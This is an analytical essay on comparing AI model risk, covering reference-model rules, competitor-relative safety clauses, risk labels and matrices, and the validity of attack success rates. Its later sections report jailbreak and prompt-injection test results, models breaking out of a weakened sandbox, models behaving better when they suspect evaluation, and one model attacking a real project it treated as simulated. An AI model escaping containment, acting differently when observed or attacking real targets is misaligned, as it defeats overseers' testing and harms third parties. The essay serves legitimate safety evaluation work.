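American law has relied on chains of comparisons for medical devices since 1976. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can sell most moderate-risk devices after showing "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, so a chain can go back to products on sale before 1976, which had never needed this kind of review.

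Showing that a device is equivalent to a bad predicate doesn't show that it is safe. Boston Scientific withdrew its ProteGen sling, a mesh for treating urinary incontinence, in 1999 after reports of injuries. By then another manufacturer had used it as a predicate, and that manufacturer's sling became a predicate for others. DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip also reached American patients through the 510(k) route, without a clinical trial of its own. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. The following year a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the route was not designed to establish whether devices were safe and effective, and recommended replacing it.

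These are well-known failures, and most cleared devices never face a serious recall, so we can't infer from them how often long chains go wrong. The comparison spares patients and manufacturers new trials for every minor change to a syringe or wheelchair. It works best when the predicate has a good safety record and the change is small enough that the record still applies.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a similar shortcut. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger such as help with biological weapons, a developer may classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The developer must know the reference model well, including its capabilities and safeguards, and must have no reasonable grounds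 to think its risks are unacceptable.

To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin, though the developer may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and there must be no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. A developer whose model qualifies doesn't need the independent external evaluations that the Code otherwise expects.

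The Code's requirements for a reference model are stricter than American law's requirements for a predicate, because someone must judge the reference model's own risk acceptable. A bare comparison lacks that baseline. But the Code's allowances for negligible margins and minor gains can add up. If a developer could use each qualifying model as the reference for the next, a series of minor gains might leave its latest model far from the last one that somebody assessed in full. Comparing every new model with the same fully assessed model would prevent this.

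### When a competitor sets the baseline

Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how AI developers will manage severe risks. At least six of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. This could mean that a company relaxes its safeguards when a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

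Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to lower its own safety requirements only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A broader clause, added in October 2024 and kept in the May 2025 version, covered a rival that passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its requirements, because the extra risk attributable to it would be small, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 policy contains a similar commitment to acknowledge risk.

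OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, with stricter conditions. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

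The other companies' provisions were less explicit. Google DeepMind said it might adjust its recommended security if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that offers nothing beyond what others already provide might not reach them. Microsoft considered the capability a model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weights models, which anyone can download. Amazon used a similar test that didn't mention competitors, but "existing tools" might include their models.

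The argument for these clauses is that a company may not make the world noticeably safer by spending heavily to block dangerous help that anyone can already get from a rival's model. It may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't spend on safeguards, although Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers too.

They argue that total risk would stay the same only under conditions that may not hold. For deliberate misuse, attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two models together. Some attackers might not realise that a less famous model could help them, or might lack the computing power and skill to run it themselves. Models with different strengths can also do more harm together than either could alone.

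Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack. 300 know about a rival's unprotected model and would use it. The other 700 try the company's better-known model, whose safeguards stop nine in ten of them, so 370 people get help in total. If the company drops its safeguards to match the rival, all 1,000 get help, and the risk rises to 2.7 times its previous level. But if 950 of the 1,000 would have used the rival's model anyway, the number who get help rises only from 955 to 1,000, or about 5%. The company's decision depends on how many attackers would use the rival's model, which the company probably doesn't know.

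The number of accidents depends on how many people use each model. Williams and colleagues mention harmful health advice, help with suicide attempts and damage to users' mental health. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that weak safeguards lead to serious harm for 1 in 100,000 users a year and strong ones for 1 in 1,000,000. A rival with weak safeguards has 10 million users, and a company with strong ones has 50 million. Together, the two models seriously harm 150 people a year. If the company weakens its safeguards to match the rival's, the total rises to 600, because its own users now face the higher risk, even though a weaker model was already available elsewhere.

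Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. Adding a second such model could double the probability of an escape. If the events were independent, six such models would bring the total to about 5.9%. The company that released the sixth could truthfully say it had added less than one percentage point, but none of the others would have added more than one. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code, which would raise the total.

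The company must also correctly judge what its rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter protections, even though it had full access to the model. Rivals' safeguards are even harder to assess, because companies keep some of them secret and outsiders may not be able to detect others from a model's behaviour.

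Mistakes here could easily compound, because a company is likely to think better of its own safeguards than of a competitor's. In a hypothetical case, two companies start with equally effective safeguards, and each underestimates the other's by 20%. Each lowers its own to 5% above its estimate of the other's, believing it is still more protective. After five rounds of this, their safeguards are only about 42% as effective as at the start. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer wouldn't prevent this unless its assessment was accurate, though its commitment to share supporting information might help outsiders notice the error.

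Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could fall even if every assessment were accurate. In a race to the bottom, one careless developer gives all the others a reason to relax at once, so the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. In the slower "boiling frog" version, each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody keeps track of the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that developers' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". Williams and colleagues base their arguments on incentives and don't estimate how likely either outcome is or how much risk it would add.

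Other industries rarely let a company justify a risk by pointing to a competitor's. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could make a similar defence, that the worker would have become ill without it, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

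European AI rules are unclear on this point. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code of Practice appears to let developers compare themselves with openly available models when deciding how well to protect a model against theft, but it is less clear whether they can do the same for safety risks. The Code also requires a developer to know its reference model well. This would make a competitor's closed model hard to use, because the competitor has reason to keep details of its safeguards private.

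## Risk labels such as "low" and "high"

A developer can avoid naming a reference model by giving its own model a risk rating such as "low". Such a rating often gives only a rank, although it seems to state an absolute level of risk. When Anthropic's rating moved from "very low" to "low", readers learned that the risk had gone up one level, but not how large it was at either level.

People attach different numbers to the same word. *What Is My Cancer Risk?* (Waters, Sullivan and colleagues, 2009) reports that "small" can mean 2% to some people and 10% to others. If two developers call the chance of an accident "small", one meaning 2% and the other 10%, their models look equally safe, although one is five times as likely to cause an accident.

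### What people take the words to mean

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had about 65% in mind. This startled the official, whose colleagues had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

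Patients vary just as much. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands words for medical risks and whether people prefer words or numbers. The average interpretation of "rare" was 7% in one study and 21% in another, and the averages for "common" ranged from 34% to 71%. Individual answers varied far more, ranging from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common" in the four studies that reported ranges.

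Andreadis and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that nothing guarantees that patients will see a "common" outcome as likelier than a "rare" one. The overlapping answers for the two words may come from different people, and someone who reads "rare" as 50% may well read "common" as 90%. The average estimates stayed in order, at 10% for "rare", 18% for "uncommon" and 59% for "common". But neighbouring words could be almost indistinguishable, as "very common" averaged 60%, about one point above "common".

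### Numbers attached to words

Kent responded to the Yugoslav episode by drawing up a table of odds. The first draft had 11 phrases, but Kent cut them to five because he decided that the evidence could not justify such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them.

| Phrase | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87% to 99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63% to 87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40% to 60% |
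| Probably not | 30% | 20% to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2% to 12% |

Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds the analysts could not estimate at all, and wanted them to stop writing phrases such as "serious possibility".

Some of Kent's colleagues objected that the table gave language a false precision. They also pointed out, as Kent admitted, that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the words. In its later introduction to Kent's essay, the CIA concedes that the attempt to quantify these judgements did not prevail. A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

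In 2015 a directive for US intelligence agencies assigned probability ranges to seven sets of terms, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Neither scale has a phrase for a chance of 1 in 10,000, so neither could distinguish between most of the catastrophic risks that concern AI developers.

Drug labels use a scale that goes much lower. In 1998 the European Commission recommended words for the frequency of side effects, each with a fixed range. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials in which some people read the word and others read a number. The table shows the official meanings, the average interpretations that Andreadis and colleagues calculated, and how much higher estimates were in the trials when people read words instead of numbers.

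| Word | Official meaning | Average reading | Extra when people read the word instead of a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 32 percentage points |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 35 percentage points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 11 percentage points |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 10 percentage points |

On average, people take "rare" to mean a chance at least 100 times the official one. Most of the trials asked people to imagine taking a drug, but real patients also overestimated the risk. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 120 people taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and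 2.1%.

Numbers brought estimates much closer to the truth, and people who saw them were more willing to take the drug, but some error remained. Even the 2.1% is over 20 times the top of the official range for "rare". Büchter and colleagues found that only 9% to 50% of people who received a number gave the correct probability afterwards, in the trials that reported this.

The words conveyed the order of risks better than their size, though not reliably. Yang and colleagues report a survey of 1,003 English adults in which 84.4% correctly thought that a "very common" mild side effect would affect more than 1 person in 10, and 81.2% wrongly thought the same of a "common" one. In the same survey, 45.0% considered "common" side effects likely or very likely, compared with 5.8% for "rare" ones.

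These readers had to guess the official ranges, but a label can also affect estimates when the number is printed beside it. In a trial with 339 people, adding the word to the number raised estimates for every side effect the researchers asked about, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Waters and colleagues still recommend using both, because people given only a number are left unsure whether, say, a 7% lifetime risk of breast cancer is high. A comparison can supply this context without a label. For example, "1 in 10,000 a year, about the same as with the previous model" is more informative than "1 in 10,000 a year (low)".

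These studies all tested words for how often something happens, and none tested "low risk" as a description of an AI model. "Low" might make people underestimate a risk, even though "rare" makes them overestimate one.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations assign risk labels using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating or a colour. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guide for people who manage the safety of military equipment, describes grids with three to eight bands on each side.

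Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that risk matrices can give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example that uses a matrix from an American military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The first would get the lowest severity rating and be rated a medium risk overall, while the second would be rated a high risk. But the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

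The same thing can happen in a two-by-two matrix. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, a severity of 1 means a $10 billion loss, and the assessor rates anything above 0.5 "high" and anything below it "low". The figures in the table are invented.

| Model | Probability | Severity | Ratings | Expected harm | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.51 | 0.51 | high, high | 0.26 | $2.6 billion |
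| H | 0.49 | 1.0 | low, high | 0.49 | $4.9 billion |
| J | 0.95 | 0.95 | high, high | 0.90 | $9.0 billion |

G gets a worse overall rating than H because G rates high on both scales and H on only one, but H's expected harm is nearly twice as large. G and J get the same rating, although J's expected harm is about 3.5 times G's. Someone who saw only the ratings would put G and J first and treat them as equally urgent.

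Krisper explains three conditions that Cox proposed for a sound matrix. The most basic is that every risk in the lowest class must be smaller than every risk in the highest. The invented grid passes, because expected harm is at most 0.25 when both scales are low and at least 0.25 when both are high. Another condition is that a small change must not move a risk straight from the lowest class to the highest. The grid fails this one, because raising both probability and severity from 0.49 to 0.51 moves a model from the lowest class to the highest, while expected harm rises only from 0.24 to 0.26. The third is that risks with the same rating should be roughly equal in size, which G and J are not. Krisper reports Cox's proof that no matrix built on ordinal scales can be fully consistent.

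Some methods turn the bands into numbers and multiply them, which adds another source of error. In Krisper's example, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months, so the car loses about 26 litres a year and the plane loses 200. (Krisper gives 100 litres for the car, but half a litre a week comes to 26.) The car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which gives 6, while the plane scores 4 and 1, which gives 4. A reader relying on the scores would think the car leaks more, when the plane leaks almost eight times as much.

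### How often a matrix gets the order wrong

Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The other pairs can still come out in the right order, but the ratings don't guarantee it. In the invented grid, the ratings guarantee the right order only when one risk is low on both scales and the other is high on both. If probability and severity are independent and every value is equally likely, this is true of one pair in eight. Under the same assumptions, the grid puts about 58% of all pairs in the right order, gives 37% the same overall rating and puts 5% in the wrong order. When it does rank one risk above another, it is right about 92% of the time.

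The result depends heavily on the assumption that probability and severity are independent. For many dangers, probability falls as severity rises. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* describes this pattern as common in terrorism assessments. Cox showed that this pattern can make a risk matrix "worse than useless", because its rankings are then less accurate than random ones.

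Suppose the probability and severity of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both scales and has an expected harm of 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is high on one scale, so it gets a worse rating, but its expected harm is only 0.09. In this case, every risk that is high on one scale has a smaller expected harm than every risk that is low on both. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of risks with different ratings in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would rank half of them correctly on average.

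AI developers often have to weigh frequent minor harms, such as bad advice, against very unlikely disasters. They should therefore be wary of a matrix whose highest ratings go to risks that are moderately likely and moderately severe.

### The defence of matrices

Risk matrices are quick and familiar, and they put many risks on one page. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, says they can be very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. The UK Ministry of Defence says that if an organisation can express different kinds of loss in common terms, such as money, a single matrix can show which issues matter most. For a team with 40 possible problems and one afternoon, a matrix may be good enough to decide which ones to study properly.

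The bands can also have numbers. If a cell means a probability of 1% to 5% a year and a loss of $1 billion to $10 billion, the expected harm is between $10 million and $500 million a year. This range is wide, but a reader can compare it with a threshold or another model's range, which isn't possible with "medium" alone.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. In the first, people who used an ordinary matrix to compare flood risks averaged 7.6 correct answers out of 18, while people who read a short paragraph of text averaged 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

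In the second experiment, each band on the axes stood for a likelihood or impact five times greater than the one before. Some people saw the bands numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The first group averaged 7.6 correct answers and the second 10.4. The improvement remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the axis. The second numbering helped because people no longer had to remember that a step from 4 to 5 was a fivefold increase.

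Colours cause problems too. A leaflet by Cambridge's Winton Centre, which studies how to communicate risk, reports that people were biased towards choices that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. Someone with the bias might prefer a safeguard that moves a model just from red into yellow over one that removes more risk but leaves the model in red. A review of 30 oil-industry papers, summarised in JPT, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine, found that most assigned colours to their grids inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

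The defence of such labels is strongest when assessors know so little that they can't rank the risks within a class. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* points out that labels preserve the order of risks only if nobody can rank the risks that share a label, and advises against giving two risks the same label when one seems larger. The top label is the most misleading because it often has no upper limit. A class for illness rates above 20% includes both 21% and 90%. A "critical" rating for AI models could similarly cover both a model that barely qualifies and one that is a hundred times as dangerous.

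When time is short, *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* recommends either a very simple numerical estimate with only the essential factors or plain expert judgement, which is at least openly subjective, unlike a method that only looks objective. This is sensible for a handful of AI models. Two numbers per model, probability and severity, can be multiplied and take little longer to write down than two labels.

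Even a risk matrix that never ranked a smaller risk above a larger one would be a poor guide to spending, because it would ignore correlations between projects. Cox described this problem for hazard rankings in 2009, and it applies equally to business risk matrices. Cox's remedy is to choose the set of projects that works best as a whole, which requires estimates of how much each project reduces risk and how the results are correlated.

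### Strength of evidence and size of risk

Some labels that look like risk ratings grade something else. In October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), put processed meat in Group 1, its class for things that cause cancer in humans, alongside tobacco smoking and asbestos. WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a Q&A on the decision, explains that the classes describe how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes.

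WHO cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat and about 1 million from tobacco, roughly 29 times as many. That gap depends partly on how many people smoke and how many eat a lot of processed meat, so it doesn't measure the danger to one person. WHO also reported that each 50-gram portion of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%, but calculating a person's actual risk from that figure requires knowing their baseline risk.

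A hazard with a lower evidence grade can do more harm than one with a higher grade. IARC classed red meat as "probably carcinogenic", a lower grade than processed meat, because the evidence was limited. Yet WHO cited an estimate of 50,000 deaths a year from diets high in red meat if the link is causal, which is more than the estimate for processed meat.

Journalists struggled with the distinction. Smithsonian Magazine's *5 Things to Know About the WHO’s Statement on Red Meat* called the system "pretty confusing" and noted that processed meat was now in the same class as plutonium. MPR News' *Processed and red meat could cause cancer?* (2015) correctly said that processed meat was less dangerous than smoking, but in the same answer described the shared class as a "category of cancer risk". The same problem arose in 2011, when IARC classed mobile phone use as "possibly carcinogenic". Most participants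 in an online survey about that announcement misunderstood both the probability and the size of the increase in risk, and greatly overestimated the danger.

AI developers can create the same confusion when they apply stricter protections as a precaution. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, so the stricter level did not show that Opus 4 was more dangerous than a model at the lower level.

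"Clearly more dangerous" can mean either that the evidence is clear or that the gap between the models is wide. Suppose Model B gives harmful answers in 1.2% of 100,000 attempts and Model A in 1.0% of another 100,000. The evidence that B is worse is very strong, but the gap is only 0.2 percentage points. If instead B gives harmful answers in 3 of 10 attempts and A in none of 10, the gap could be enormous, but the evidence is weak enough that chance could easily explain the difference. A reviewer rating both results on one scale from "low" to "high" would have to decide whether the scale measured the evidence or the gap.

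## Comparisons drawn from safety tests

Safety tests produce numbers, so a claim based on them can include a magnitude. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a model to do something it should refuse. If hypothetical Models A and B have rates of 10% and 40%, B's rate on the test is four times A's. But in real use, B could be more than four times as dangerous as A, or no more dangerous.

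### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken claims that one AI system is more dangerous than another to clinical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors use these percentages to estimate survival in a wider population that includes future patients. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the result would be useless, however many patients had taken part.

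Chouldechova and colleagues hold that two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. One is conceptual coherence, meaning the underlying quantities are worth comparing, as two three-year survival rates are. The other is measurement validity, meaning each rate accurately measures its quantity. Testers can check these conditions only if they have stated what counts as a success, which harmful requests they care about and what the attacker can do. The studies that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed often defined the attack success rate ambiguously, and the published code often left out the calculation.

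Developers sometimes disclose that the scores they list for a test aren't comparable. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives Claude Mythos 5.2 a score of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber a score of 61%. According to a footnote, the two labs' scores are based on different tasks, so the gap of 15 percentage points doesn't show which model is better at cybersecurity.

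### Retries

An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests that got an answer, rather than the share of attempts that worked. Testers who try each request many times and count it as a success if any attempt works will therefore report a higher rate than testers who try each request once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

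Chouldechova and colleagues found that a widely cited study of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, compared two attacks that had been given unequal numbers of attempts. The study reported that its new attack worked on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. But the researchers had collected 392 answers per request with the new attack and picked the one that a scoring program rated most harmful, while they collected only one answer per request with the older attack. An attack that works only 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time.

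The number of attempts also changes the ratio between two models, just as the length of the period changed the ratio between the blackout risks. The rates in this table are invented, and every request has the same chance of success on each attempt.

| Attempts per request | Model A (1% per attempt) | Model B (5% per attempt) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% | 2.3 |
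| 392 | 98.1% | almost 100% | 1.02 |

Allowing retries can reverse which of two models looks more dangerous. Suppose Model K answers the same 20% of harmful requests on every attempt and never answers the others, while Model L has an independent 5% chance of answering any harmful request on each attempt. With one attempt per request, K answers 20% of requests and L answers 5%. With 50 attempts, K still answers 20%, but L answers about 92% at least once.

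Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they repeated part of the Llama 2 study. Under most settings they tried, the success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20%. The success rate for the best of 49 attempts varied much more, because some settings raised many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Another study tested 17 attack methods, allowing about 50 attempts per request, against a baseline of one attempt at the plain request. For one Llama 2 model, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best method on 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts, 83% of them succeeded at least once. They used a different program to judge the answers, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the best method's apparent advantage probably came from the extra attempts.

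The number of attempts a safety test should allow depends on the attacker. Someone who has downloaded a model can try thousands of times, whereas a company might close an online account after a few suspicious requests. A comparison for the downloaded model should therefore allow many attempts, and one for the online service should allow few.

### Requests and judges

Even when the number of attempts is the same, the requests may not be harmful. The study of 17 methods used 160 requests meant to break AI companies' rules, including questions about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would get a rate of 100% for behaviour that is mostly harmless or debatable.

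Testers usually rely on a program, often another AI model, to judge whether each answer is harmful. The judge misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. If α is the true share of harmful answers, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of harmful answers flagged) × α + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, which gives a measured harmful-answer rate of 46%. For the second model it flags 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it.

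Differences in a judge's false alarm rate between models matter most when harmful answers are rare, because false alarms can then outnumber real cases. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of those. If it wrongly flags 1% of one model's harmless answers and 3% of the other's, the measured rates are 1.9% and 3.9%.

Changing the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded has reversed a published ranking. One team, whose results Chouldechova and colleagues cite, tried the same attack on two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which made Haiku look easier to attack instead of Sonnet.

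*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that Chouldechova and colleagues' argument is qualitative, because it doesn't show how much evidence is missing or when more data would help. The objection is fair, but the formula addresses part of it. More tests reduce random error but not the judge's bias. Testers can check a sample of each model's answers by hand to estimate the judge's two error rates, then solve the formula for α. In the example with 46% and 60%, this gives an α of 50% for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy separately for each model.

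A single successful attack in a safety test proves that a weakness exists, and the developer can fix it without comparing attack success rates.

### Sampling error

In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often its models broke out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, and in most of them a model could succeed only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The table compares four other Claude models with Mythos 5.2. The calculation in the last column assumes independent trials, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it is real (80% power).

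| Model | Rate | Ratio to Mythos 5.2 | Trials needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 1.06 | about 120,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 1.6 | about 1,500 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 6.8 | about 50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 12.6 | about 20 |

If each model attempted 1,800 scenarios once, Mythos 5.2 left the sandbox in about 56 and Opus 5.5 in about 59. Two models with identical true rates would differ by at least that much roughly three times in four. The results are also consistent with a true rate for Opus 5.5 anywhere from about 1 percentage point below that of Mythos 5.2 to 1.4 points above it, so they don't show that the two are equally safe.

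The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance, and the true ratio in this test is probably between 10 and 16. Both calculations are approximate. Many of the 1,800 scenarios may be variations on a few themes, which would make them less informative than 1,800 independent trials. But if every model faced the same scenarios, the testers could compare the models scenario by scenario and might detect smaller differences.

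### Models that suspect a test

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic studied how awareness of being tested affected an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model said it suspected a test about 13% of the time, much more often than its predecessors. When researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, it voiced suspicion less often and in some cases misbehaved more often. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained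 only part of its improvement. Anthropic said it could not rule out that this awareness was partly responsible for the model's low rate of deception in tests.

A difference in how often two models suspect they are being tested can reverse a comparison between them. In an invented example, each model misbehaves in 1% of the tests in which it suspects this.

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests in which it suspects a test | 80% | 20% |
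| Misbehaves when it suspects nothing | 10% | 4% |
| Measured rate | 2.8% | 3.4% |

Model M has the lower measured rate of misbehaviour, but if neither model suspects a test in real use, M will misbehave 2.5 times as often as model N. Counting how often each model says it suspects a test helps only partly, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its real behaviour worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project outside the test. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated to justify its actions. A model that mistakes real targets for simulated ones might do things it would otherwise refuse, so testers can't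 assume that test awareness always lowers the measured risk.

### DeepSeek and later Chinese models

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested its R1 model with 50 common jailbreak prompts. These prompts are meant to get around a model's safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reports that R1 failed to block any of them. Based on that result, the true success rate for prompts of that kind is probably at least 93%. This is strong evidence that R1's refusals were easy to bypass, but it doesn't show how much harm anyone could do with the answers.

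Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that February that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other model in Anthropic's tests of whether models give out rare information useful for making biological weapons. He also said that he didn't consider DeepSeek's models literally dangerous in this respect yet, although they might soon be. The two statements are consistent, because a model can rank last by refusing nothing while its answers are still too weak to make an attack much more likely. Someone who repeated only the ranking would leave out Amodei's view of the absolute risk.

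In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a larger comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

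These figures include a baseline and a size, which most claims of this kind lack. The jailbreaking results give a ratio of about 12 and a difference of 86 percentage points, far too large for judge errors or chance to explain easily. They apply to one technique, and to DeepSeek's models without extra filters a company might add. Ticong (2025) notes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the models from their downloadable files instead of using DeepSeek's own service. That test is useful to a company that plans to host the model itself, but it is less informative about the risk to users of DeepSeek's app.

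CAISI also found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. So the DeepSeek models were more likely to comply with an attacker's request but less able to carry it out. Compliance may matter more for a phishing email, which even a weak model can write, while ability may matter more for a sophisticated attack on a power company.

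Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that DeepSeek's weakness shows why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That claim went much further than CAISI's tests, which covered one foreign company and measured how often models complied, not how much damage followed.

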